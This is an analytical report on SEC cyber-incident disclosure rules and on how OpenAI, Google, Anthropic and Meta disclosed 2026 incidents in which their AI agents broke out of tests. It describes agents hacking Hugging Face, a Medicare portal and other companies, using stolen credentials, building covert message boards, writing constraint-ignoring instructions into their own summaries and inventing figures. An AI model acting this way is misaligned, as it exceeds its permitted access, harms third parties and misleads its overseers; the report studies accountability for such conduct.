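There is better evidence that companies filed out of caution. They made 32% of filings within four days of discovering an incident and another 46% within five to eight days. The SEC had expected that filings would rarely be due within a week of discovery, because companies would need time to judge materiality. Fewer than 10% of companies specified a material impact, although only material incidents have to be disclosed. Reed suggests in IT Brew's *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year* (2025) that companies were trying to avoid SEC claims that they had failed to disclose.

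Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) explains that the SEC's staff issued guidance on 21 May 2024 because companies were using Item 1.05 for incidents that were not material. The staff suggested that companies report such incidents voluntarily under Item 8.01, a catch-all for other events. Item 1.05 filings then fell significantly and Item 8.01 filings rose.

Later counts show that the change lasted. JD Supra's *Recent Developments Relating to the SEC’s Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* describes a survey of about 80 disclosures from the second half of 2024. Companies reported a material incident in only ten of them and said the incident was not material in nearly 40. By May 2026 the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton had counted 29 companies that used Item 1.05 and 50 that used the voluntary route. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), most incidents that companies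 first reported voluntarily were never found to be material.

*Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) sorted filings by content instead of item number. It found 309 about cybersecurity incidents, of which 48 used Item 1.05. Roughly two-thirds of such filings since the rule took effect have used other items, which implies about 145 filings since then and about 165 before. Many companies were therefore disclosing incidents before a rule specifically required it.

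A voluntary filing is still disclosure, and it probably harms the company less than a required one because it doesn't concede that the incident matters to investors. But many of the extra filings seem to concern minor incidents. In Amir and colleagues' data, share prices didn't fall after attacks that companies called immaterial, so a company had little to gain by hiding one. Withholding an incident matters most when it is serious, and the number of filings doesn't show whether managers now disclose serious incidents more often.

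A better test would be to apply Amir and colleagues' method to the years since 2023 and see whether outsiders now expose a smaller share of the attacks that companies knew about. Researchers could also check whether the surges in stolen data that Brau and colleagues tracked now lead to official disclosures more often or sooner.

### How investors reacted

Business groups had warned that the rule would hurt companies. Intelligize's *Cyber Disclosure Rules Yet to Cause Market Declines Once Feared* reports research that found only minimal losses. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) compared each company's closing share price on the day before an Item 1.05 filing with its price five trading days after. Prices fell on average, and more at smaller companies. Unlike Amir and colleagues, the study did not adjust for movements in the wider market, so a general fall in share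 prices that week would look like a reaction to the filing.

If the losses are small, fear for the share price is a weak reason for a listed company to stay silent. But the average may be misleading, because the cautious filings of early 2024 would pull it towards zero. A company with a serious incident could expect to lose much more.

The rule also requires annual statements about how companies manage cyber risk. *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (2026), a peer-reviewed study, analysed 3,440 of these statements from 2024 and found that their quality varied. The statements describe a company's precautions, so they don't show whether it has hidden an incident.

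### Blackmail and enforcement

The rule gave criminals a new way to pressure their victims. A ransomware gang, which steals or locks a company's data and demands payment, reported one of its victims to the SEC to make it pay, according to American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*. Erez Liebermann, a partner at Debevoise and former SEC enforcement official, says that attackers have mentioned the disclosure requirements in ransom negotiations.

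The gang in this case can decide whether to expose the incident, so it largely controls p. It can also threaten the company with K, which the rule has raised. A company that files promptly removes this threat. Liebermann objects that the attacker learns from the filing that the theft or outage is material, which may strengthen the attacker's negotiating position.

When a rogue agent breaks into a system, there is usually no criminal who could profit from exposing the break-in. But if the developer had a duty to file, a contractor or former employee who knew about the break-in could threaten to expose it.

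How much the rule adds to K also depends on whether companies expect the SEC to enforce it. On 22 October 2024, the SEC charged four listed technology companies with making materially misleading disclosures about cyber risks and incidents, according to JD Supra's *The Justice Insiders Podcast*. Because the charges were for misleading statements, other companies could respond by writing more accurate filings or by saying less.

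The SEC then dropped one of its best-known cybersecurity cases, against the software company SolarWinds and its chief information security officer. Hackers had used a SolarWinds product to get into customers' networks. The SEC ended the litigation on 20 November 2025, according to uinat.pages.dev's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules 2026 Update* (2026). Companies may now expect milder enforcement than they did in 2024, although an incident they hide today could come out under a stricter SEC.

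### Whether the rule will last

DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025) reports that five banking associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to rescind Item 1.05. In April 2026 they asked it to rescind both Item 1.05 and the annual statements, or at least to narrow them, according to freewritings.law. The commission is fairly sympathetic. Its chair, Paul Atkins, wants to cut disclosure requirements, and Hester Peirce, a commissioner who voted against the rule in 2023, is now in the majority.

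Even so, Item 1.05 appears to have remained in force unchanged through 2026. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide from the data vendor sec-api.io, mentions that River Financial filed under it on 25 June and later amended the filing three times. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), dated 23 November, describes proposed changes to executive-pay disclosure, quarterly reporting and the duties of smaller and newly listed companies. Its account of the disclosure reforms includes no proposal to change Item 1.05.

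The SEC is also reviewing Regulation S-K line by line. That regulation requires the annual cyber statements, while Item 1.05 of Form 8-K requires the incident reports, so the SEC could abolish the statements and keep the reports. Mayer Brown's *Chair Atkins Addresses Materiality And Shareholder Proposal Reform* reports that in July Atkins spoke favourably of letting companies omit anything immaterial from their Regulation S-K disclosures. Applying that principle to Item 1.05 would change little, because it already covers only material incidents.

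The banks mainly argue that other attackers can learn from a public filing which companies are vulnerable, and that AI will help them use that information quickly. They would rather report confidentially to their own regulators. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a think tank that backed mandatory incident reporting, answers that companies don't have to reveal in a filing how the attackers got in. He also thinks confidential warnings can't replace public filings, because warnings help defenders, while filings let investors judge how well a company manages its risks.

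The banks' argument is weaker when a developer's agent has attacked somebody else, because the vulnerable system then belongs to the victim, whom the developer may not need to name. Confidential reporting isn't a ready substitute for public disclosure. If the SEC repealed Item 1.05, a bank would still have to notify its regulator of a serious hack, but Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires AI developers to report to anyone.

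### Does the rule cover a rogue agent?

The rule defines a cybersecurity incident as an "unauthorized occurrence" on or through a company's information systems that jeopardises those systems or the information in them. The occurrence can be accidental, so a rogue agent's actions may qualify even if no human hacker was involved. A series of related occurrences can also count as a single incident. A company therefore can't always judge 50 small break-ins by the same agent separately and dismiss each one.

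On the most natural reading of the rule, an occurrence counts as a company's cybersecurity incident only if it jeopardises that company's own systems. Suppose an agent uses a developer's machine to break into a stranger's server and damages nothing at the developer. The break-in happened through the developer's systems but put the stranger's at risk, so the developer would not have had a cybersecurity incident, however badly the stranger suffered.

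A lawyer could argue otherwise, because the definition refers twice to the systems of "a registrant" (a company that files with the SEC) and doesn't expressly say that the two registrants must be the same company. But the SEC's summary of the rule refers to incidents that companies "experience", and its definition of information systems is about the company's own information and operations. Both suggest that the SEC had the affected company in mind.

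The table shows how the natural reading applies to several events. Where the answer is yes, the company has to file only if it is listed and the incident is material.

| Event | Does it jeopardise the company's own systems or data? | Is it a cybersecurity incident for that company? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's agent breaks into a stranger's server | No | No, though it is for the stranger |
| The agent disables the developer's monitoring software | Yes | Yes |
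| The agent copies the developer's model weights to an outside server | Yes | Yes |
| The agent breaks into an outside platform where the developer keeps its own data | Yes, because systems the developer uses count | Yes |
| The agent sends the police a false tip | No | No |
| A customer's agent attacks strangers from a rented cloud account | Usually not | Usually not for the host |

Some break-ins could still fall under the rule through the second row. An agent that has to defeat a safeguard before it can reach outsiders may jeopardise the developer's own systems in the process. But the developer might then focus its filing on the failed safeguard and its effect on the company, and say little about the outsider's server.

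Item 1.05 probably didn't require Google's listed parent, Alphabet, to disclose the Gemini incident, even if investors would have considered it important. The incident happened during an outside laboratory's test, so the attack may not have gone through systems that Google owned or used, and the three victims' systems were not Google's.

Older disclosure duties may fill part of the gap. In 2011, SEC staff issued guidance that a company must disclose material information about cyber incidents if omitting it would make its other required disclosures misleading. A listed developer that tells investors its agents run in secure isolation may therefore have to disclose that one escaped. This duty also depends on materiality, and it may not arise until the company's next regular report.

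A victim's filing under the rule can also expose a rogue agent. In June 2024 hackers attacked CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealerships. According to CyberScoop's *Study finds ‘significant uptick’ in cybersecurity disclosures to SEC*, CDK's parent company did not expect a material impact despite a $25 million ransom payment, but some dealership companies filed disclosures about the harm they suffered. If a developer's agent broke into a listed company, that company's filing could make the break-in public. This raises p for the developer even when the developer has no duty to file, provided the victim notices the break-in and somebody traces it to the agent.

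### Materiality at a trillion-dollar company

Even when the definition covers an event, a very large company may reasonably conclude that it isn't material. Uber's $148 million settlement would be about 0.015% of the value of a $1 trillion company. Reed told CyberScoop that an identical breach might require disclosure by one company but not another, depending on the company's size and how well it responds.

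The rule is a poor fit for rogue AI activity because much of the harm may fall on outsiders, whose losses count only to the extent that they affect the company's investors, for example through lawsuits or lost customers. If a small developer's agent and a large developer's agent did identical damage to the same hospital, the small developer might have to report it while the large one did not.

A break-in that costs almost nothing to repair can still be material, because it may lead regulators to restrict the company's main product. The SEC lists possible regulatory action among the effects that companies should consider. That risk matters more to a company that sells little besides AI models than to one that earns most of its money from advertising. The EU's AI Office opened an investigation after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and a listed company in OpenAI's position would have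 struggled to dismiss that as unimportant to investors.

If share prices barely move after a filing, a company loses little by disclosing, which should encourage it to do so. But small price changes also suggest that investors don't think such incidents matter much, which helps the company argue that it has no duty to file. Large companies can make that argument most easily, because their shares seem to fall least.

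Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon train AI models or rent out servers for them, and Item 1.05 applies to all four because they are listed in the US. OpenAI and Anthropic were private during the incidents of summer 2026, so it did not apply to them. Anthropic will come under the rule if its planned listing goes ahead.

Foreign companies listed in the US have a lighter duty. They must report a material incident to the SEC only if they disclose or publicise it abroad, to a stock exchange, or to their investors. A foreign developer that said nothing anywhere about a rogue agent would not have to report it to the SEC, unless another law required disclosure.

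## OpenAI's late disclosures: Hugging Face, a German wiki and Australia's Medicare portal

Item 1.05 did not cover OpenAI, so the company largely decided for itself whom to tell, and when, after its agents got into other people's systems. It made these decisions in three incidents. Agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Agents filled a disused German wiki with messages to one another. One agent got into non-public parts of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

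In each case somebody other than OpenAI made the incident public first, but the delays behind the three cases were quite different.

| | Hugging Face | German wiki | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 11–13 July | Spring | 18 June |
| OpenAI learned of it | 20 July | Not known | August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | Not known | 10 September |
| First public account | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 4 September, by researchers | 23 September, by the prime minister |
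| OpenAI's public account | 21 July | 5 September | 23 September |
| Detection delay | 9 days | Not known | 44–74 days |
| Notification delay | Under a day | Not known | 10–40 days |
| Publication delay | 1 day | Probably weeks or longer | 23–53 days |

The detection delays run from the first day of each incident. The Medicare delays are ranges because the only known date of discovery is "August". If OpenAI waited a month before it notified Australia, as Fischer and Presta write, it learned of the breach on about 10 August, and the three Medicare delays are roughly 53, 31 and 44 days.

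### Hugging Face: a fast report after missed warnings

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had attacked it. It had called the FBI before OpenAI contacted it about the attack, according to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI describes what its staff did in those days. On 17 July they contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems, and within six hours staff were stopping the hacking test the agents were taking. On 20 July they found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to replace the logins.

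Hugging Face had already replaced two of the logins, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies had been investigating the same attack. OpenAI found out that it was responsible when it tried to get the logins revoked, which Willison (2026) calls his favourite detail of the story in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The next day OpenAI (2026) published what it called preliminary findings.

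Nothing here suggests that OpenAI withheld information from 20 July onwards. But a quick report is weak evidence of candour when the victim already holds records that point to the company. Under the decision rule, a company that is nearly certain to be exposed should disclose if it expects even a small extra penalty for silence. OpenAI's staff approached Hugging Face about the logins before they knew what Hugging Face had found, which is stronger evidence of candour.

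The detection delay could easily have been longer, because OpenAI's monitoring did not flag the attack on Hugging Face. The alert of 19 July came from a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI describes as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Staff discovered the break-in while investigating that later attack.

The warnings before the attack are more awkward for the company:

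- Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and getting internet access that OpenAI had disallowed.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. They took the server offline that day, told the maker of its software about the flaw on 6 July, and resumed the tests on 7 July.

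Agents were back on the open internet on 8 July and inside Hugging Face three days later.

People at OpenAI noticed signs three times and underestimated them each time. OpenAI writes that the message board's existence and significance were not apparent at the time to the leaders responsible for incident response. It concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

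On 5 July, the responders already had evidence that agents had taken over a company server, so "hindsight" seems a generous description. They treated the event as a software flaw and handled that part well, telling the vendor within a day. They seem to have paid much less attention to how the agents had looked for the flaw and used it. Under the federal definition published in October, what the agents did before 5 July would probably count as a control incident even if they had never touched Hugging Face.

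OpenAI left these earlier events out of its first post, perhaps because its investigation was a day old and had not yet connected them. It described them at length in August. Between the two accounts, Reuters reported some of the early signs, citing unnamed sources. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when Reuters asked what they were. The main dates in the Reuters story match those OpenAI later published.

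OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to review only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore can't settle how much OpenAI's staff understood in May and June, and public information about the earlier warnings comes mostly from OpenAI or anonymous sources.

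### The German wiki: known and not disclosed

DSEwiki, a website where German software developers once kept shared notes, had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on it and rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. They published their findings on 4 September, and the next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

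Reuters reported that OpenAI officials knew about the wiki incident and chose not to disclose it, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*, also citing Reuters, adds that the company's leaders kept the incident hidden while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. The two articles disagree about the order of events. CNA puts the wiki incident in the spring, whereas TechRadar puts it shortly after the Hugging Face attack. CNA is the better authority because it carries the Reuters text, which TechRadar paraphrases.

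OpenAI knew about the posts and decided not to tell the public, so it withheld information. Its reasons remain an open question. OpenAI said the posts did not amount to a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It also said that before that summer it had treated misalignment "largely as a research question", to write up in research publications. Misalignment is OpenAI's broad term for behaviour that does not match a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits.

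The claim that this was not a security incident may be correct, since wikis are meant for visitors to edit and an agent may be able to post on one without breaking in. But that only shows that the category fits poorly, because OpenAI's agents still left thousands of messages on someone else's site and went beyond what OpenAI allowed them to do, whether or not they had to get past a password.

OpenAI's earlier report of similar behaviour is harder to accept as a reason for silence. According to Fortune, OpenAI first disclosed the Hugging Face agents' message board on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, so the similarity can't explain any silence before then. Even after that date, a second message board on a stranger's public website was news, because it meant that the behaviour was not confined to one badly configured server inside OpenAI.

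OpenAI's research publishing habits are a more believable excuse for the delays. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's admission that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The company had often waited to combine several findings in one report, or had added them to the documents that accompany a new model. That habit delays dull findings as well as embarrassing ones. One case OpenAI published in September dated from October 2025 and involved a model uploading a file so that it could cite it, which the company had little reason to hide.

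Reuters reported that leaders held back the episode during a crisis, which suggests a less innocent explanation. The date of the decision would help show which explanation is right. OpenAI's account is probably right if staff decided in the spring to save the wiki for a future research paper, but not if executives first discussed it in late July and wanted to avoid a second scandal. If executives already knew about the wiki when OpenAI made its Hugging Face announcement, the publication delay was at least 46 days.

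Whatever the reason for it, OpenAI's silence backfired. The evidence was in the edit history of a website that OpenAI did not control, so exposure was much more likely than the site's obscurity might have suggested. The researchers' report also shifted attention from the odd posts to OpenAI's silence about them. OpenAI responded within a day, saying it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says it wants to create a standard*.

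CNA notes that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository, only after third parties had reported them publicly. The wiki incident was therefore not the only one OpenAI acknowledged late, although this doesn't by itself show that OpenAI knew about each incident earlier.

### The Medicare portal: found late, then told late

The Medicare breach began when OpenAI asked a model in its internal training and testing environment to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in communities in the state of Victoria, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. The model had trouble getting the figures and entered non-public areas of the portal, where it ran commands, looked at internal files and credentials, and saved files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model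 had opened patients' records.

OpenAI did not learn of the breach until August, when it was reviewing past training incidents because of the Hugging Face incident. Australia had not noticed the breach either. At a later parliamentary hearing, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that it "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

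OpenAI was in contact with the Australian government over the next several weeks, but the officials who needed to know about the breach seem not to have heard of it. *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident* (Hashim, 2026) sets out the sequence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September. On 10 September OpenAI emailed a generic address for disclosures. Ann O'Leary, its vice-president for global policy, met senior Australian officials on 14 September. Neither she nor Altman appears to have mentioned the breach. The first technical discussion took place on 22 September, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach at a press conference in New York the next day. Boston 25 News reports that he did so after a phone call with Altman.

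Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had been "thinking about this as a technical situation" and had wanted to reach their technical counterparts instead of ministers. He did not claim that either explanation was good enough.

The best argument in OpenAI's favour is that it sent the email at all. If Australia would probably never have found the breach, a company that cared only about its own expected losses would have been tempted to say nothing. According to Information Age, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, which is hard to reconcile with a general policy of concealment.

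But by September, exposure may have looked more likely. The Nightingale Collective had published its wiki findings six days before OpenAI wrote to Australia, and other outsiders were searching for traces of the company's agents. Transluce, an AI safety research organisation, reported further attempted break-ins later that month. The timing doesn't prove that fear of discovery prompted the email, and a review already under way might have produced it on the same day anyway. Still, the email can't reliably show what OpenAI would have done if no outsiders had been looking.

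Waiting for the facts is a reasonable explanation for a delay of a few days, but a weaker one for a delay of a month. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI sent the notice to a general inbox, since a short warning to a senior official would have needed no more facts than the email did. Kwon also referred to the "novelty" of the situation, but OpenAI had announced a practice that would have covered the Medicare breach before it found the breach. In a 28 July update to its Hugging Face post, it described other cases in which its models had used exposed logins and said it would "continue to notify service owners directly".

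Whether OpenAI withheld information at the September meetings depends on what Altman and O'Leary knew. If the security team had told neither of them, the silence was a failure of internal communication, which would fit Kwon's description of staff who saw only a technical problem. If Altman knew on 1 September and said nothing to Marles, he chose to withhold the information, and that was a bad decision. O'Leary's case is a little different, because OpenAI had sent the email by 14 September and she might have assumed that Australia's government had read it.

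OpenAI deliberately waited to send the email after discovering the breach, though there is no good evidence that it meant never to send it. But it said nothing publicly about the breach until Albanese did.

### Australia's response

Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform his government and that the way it did so was unacceptable. Dinheiro Vivo reports that he also raised the breach at the United Nations General Assembly. That is a large rise in S for an incident that involved no patient records, and much of it was a reaction to how OpenAI had handled the disclosure.

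On 6 October Kwon appeared in Sydney before the parliamentary joint select committee on AI. Altman had declined to attend. Kwon began by apologising and said OpenAI had "learnt our lesson that it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable". By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, within at least five federal and state government websites.

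Kwon could point to some changes. OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training tests, and an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. It told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. It was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, which Information Age says uses about 7,000 specialised processors and costs more than US$500,000 a day.

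The 48-hour notice is a large improvement on the Medicare case, but it is a single case from a week when Australian newspapers were covering OpenAI heavily. OpenAI might not notify a small company as quickly in a country where few people are following the story. The expensive review is better evidence, because OpenAI is paying to find incidents that nobody else may know about, and it will have to decide whether to disclose or hide each one.

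Australia's government has set up a taskforce to investigate the breaches and is reviewing its own IT and cybersecurity systems. It is also considering whether the Medicare hack broke Australian law and whether to make companies report AI-related cybersecurity incidents. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure because it would create "clear expectations".

His support may be sincere, but it is also in OpenAI's interest. A company that reports voluntarily looks worse than a rival that keeps quiet, even if their agents behave equally badly. If every developer has to report, customers can no longer punish only the company that discloses, and S falls for OpenAI. The wording of the duty will matter, though, because OpenAI didn't consider the wiki a security incident, and a law about "cybersecurity incidents" might not cover a similar case.

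Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, also gave evidence. He said the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website. A parliamentary committee has no practical way to check such a statement, so it has to rely on the company's search, just as Australia had to rely on OpenAI to notify it.

### The reporting framework of 16 September

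OpenAI had promised a framework after the wiki story, and 11 days later it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The framework is voluntary. It covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misalignment, so it is broader than a policy on hacking.

The process starts when an employee flags a possible incident. Senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether it needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Investigators work out what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether OpenAI should tell the public. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks with different deadlines.

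| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Large investigation | Complex; may involve notifying third parties or a wider safety review | No fixed timetable |

The framework addresses some of what went wrong. OpenAI says that it "favors disclosure even when significance is uncertain", but it did the opposite with the wiki. It can publish before it has fixed the behaviour, so an unsolved problem is no longer a reason to wait. Any employee can flag an incident, which should also leave a dated record of who noticed what. In May and June, some staff had seen the warning signs, but the leaders of incident response did not grasp them. A written flag would make that less likely, and would make it harder to claim later that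 the company hadn't known.

An employee can ask for disclosure, but OpenAI staff decide whether to publish. They use criteria that OpenAI wants to make more objective with help from other developers, outside researchers, standards bodies and regulators. The company is also still working on ways to report incidents to the US government. Until those exist, the framework is a promise by OpenAI staff to judge fairly whether to disclose incidents that would embarrass them.

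A bigger flaw in the deadlines is that the short ones apply to simple cases, while incidents that harm outsiders will tend to end up in the track without a deadline. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI would have put the Hugging Face incident in that track. Some flexibility makes sense, because an investigation involving another company's systems can take months. But a company that follows these rules exactly could regularly publish mild incidents while the serious ones remain undisclosed. Amir and colleagues' data on cyber-attacks hinted at a similar pattern, in which managers voluntarily disclosed the milder attacks and hid the worse ones.

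Companies also need separate deadlines for telling victims and telling the public. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face within a day of the discovery, long before anyone had finished investigating. At the Sydney hearing, three weeks after the framework appeared, Kwon said OpenAI would now notify affected parties even when it didn't fully understand what had happened. That rule serves victims better than anything in the three publication tracks.

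### Why Medicare was missing that day

OpenAI published six incident reports with the framework, some of them unflattering. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions to ignore its normal constraints into the summaries it used to continue its work. In another, a model that couldn't find some earnings figures searched for other people's exposed access keys, used them without permission, and then invented the figures. The six reports did not include the Medicare breach, although OpenAI had known about it for weeks and had emailed Australia six days earlier.

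Hashim treats the omission as evidence that OpenAI still wasn't disclosing incidents properly, and contrasts it with the framework's stated preference for disclosure. According to CNA, OpenAI had said the six reports were an initial set that did not cover all known or ongoing cases or reflect the full range of severity. Even with that caveat, a reader would have struggled to guess that one of the missing cases was a break-in at a foreign government's website.

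The most likely explanation is that the Medicare breach belonged in the large-investigation track. It involved a third party, OpenAI was still gathering facts, and the two sides had not yet had a technical discussion. Holding back is reasonable in that situation, since publishing before the victim has secured its system could show other attackers where to look. This reason would be more persuasive if OpenAI had been pressing Australia for a reply, but it apparently did not raise the subject at a meeting with Australian officials two days earlier. OpenAI could also have described the breach without naming the portal or the country.

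The choice of track mattered because the large-investigation track set no deadline, so OpenAI missed none. If the 12-day target had applied and had run from the day OpenAI learned of the breach, which was 31 August at the latest, the period would have ended by 17 September, six days before Albanese spoke.

Outsiders can't tell from the framework whether OpenAI is carefully investigating a missing case or would rather not discuss it. OpenAI could fix much of this with little effort by publishing the number of large investigations it has open and the date each began. On 16 September, such a list would have revealed nothing about Australia, but OpenAI would have found it awkward to leave an entry unexplained for long.

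## One testing contractor, four developers, four disclosure dates

On 18 September, two days after OpenAI published its framework, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a security test in May. Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests AI models for developers, had run the test. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Irregular said that earlier break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were part of the same issue, and that it had told the developers in late July.

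Three of the four developers went public within about a week of learning what their models had done, while Google took seven weeks. Such gaps are usually hard to interpret, because one company's incident may have been worse than another's or harder to investigate. These cases are close to a natural experiment, because the developers used the same contractor, their models got out through the same kind of fault, and they learned of it within days of each other. Because so much happened to be equal, the companies' own choices are easier to see.

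### How the models got out

Developers hire Irregular to test how well their models can hack, often before release. In a capture-the-flag test, the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. Developers deliberately switch off some safeguards for these tests, so containing the model depends heavily on Irregular's network settings.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a post from mid-August, describes the scenario behind several of the break-ins. The model had to help a malicious employee steal from a company's database. Irregular made up a name for the company and gave the model the simulated target's internal addresses. But the name matched a real website's domain, and the test machines had an internet connection they weren't supposed to have. A few models went to the real site and attacked it. Irregular says this happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000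 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

The four developers' incidents differed in their details:

- Anthropic found three. In the first, its Opus 4.7 model attacked the real company with the matching name in four separate runs, taking login details and reaching several hundred rows of live data. It recognised in every run that the company was real, and never stopped for that reason. In the second, Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
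- An OpenAI model exploited a real website whose name matched the fictional target's, then found and used login details to operate it.
- Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into one company and changed its internal systems, according to Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, who cites an unnamed source.
- Gemini guessed a password at a company with the same name as its fictional target. Web searches for that name then led it to login details in public repositories, which it used to enter two other companies' systems. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, writes that it reportedly retrieved no information.

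Irregular argued that the later disclosures did not concern "materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, disagreed in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, saying that a shared root cause doesn't make several events one incident. He is right, because Anthropic's three incidents came from three different scenarios, and only one involved the matching name. The cases have the open internet connection in common, which is enough to usefully compare their disclosure dates but not to treat the incidents as equally serious.

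### The four dates

| Developer | Incident | Learned of it | Published | Days to publication | What prompted publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April onwards | 24 July, from its own review | 30 July | 6 | Its own findings |
| OpenAI | Not stated | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August | 6 | Irregular's warning, and a UK government report due the same day |
| Meta | Not stated | Late July, from Irregular | 5 August | 5–9 | A news report earlier that day |
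| Google | May | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September | 49–53 | An inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal* |

Irregular claims to have told the developers, but in Anthropic's case the developer told Irregular. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing old test records on 23 July, found all three incidents the next day, and notified Irregular and the victims on 27 July. Neither company had known about the open connection before that review, so Irregular can't have warned Meta or Google before 27 July. The ranges in the table are based on that date and 31 July, the last day that counts as "late July".

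OpenAI's 21 July disclosure of the Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to search 141,006 test runs, which in turn led to warnings at Google, Meta and OpenAI. Neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything, so the break-ins might still be unknown without that search.

What prompted OpenAI to disclose is less clear than for the other developers. OpenAI (2026) covered the Irregular incident in the same post as the UK AI Security Institute's tests, in which OpenAI's model had also taken unauthorised actions. The institute had told OpenAI of its findings on 3 August and published them the next day. OpenAI would have had to comment on those findings anyway, and adding a second incident to the post probably did it little further harm.

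### What each company said

All four developers pointed to the test setup. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular but said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. It also said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. OpenAI said its model had mistaken the website for part of the simulation and had not needed a sophisticated escape. Meta said Irregular's misconfiguration had given its model internet access, and that the model had then behaved much like other companies' models. Meta told Fortune (2026) it would publish a "full retrospective" after investigating.

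*Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Google saw no need to announce the break-ins because its safety checks had worked as intended. *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (Senjo M R, 2026), which relays the *Journal*'s story, adds that Google said the model had stopped and done no damage, and that the company compared the incident to a bug bounty.

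Google did not tell the public about the break-ins, but it apparently made sure the victims knew, which is less harmful than keeping both uninformed. Heather Adkins, its vice-president of security engineering, said the company had "ensured the three entities were made aware", and a spokesperson said it had notified the authorities. Adkins did not say when the victims heard, so it is unknown how long Google took to notify them.

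Google's reasons for not telling the public are weak. Anthropic's research model also stopped once it judged its target to be real, and Anthropic published that case within a week. If Google's safety checks worked, they worked only after Gemini had entered three companies' systems. The comparison with a bug bounty fails because none of the companies had invited Gemini to look for flaws.

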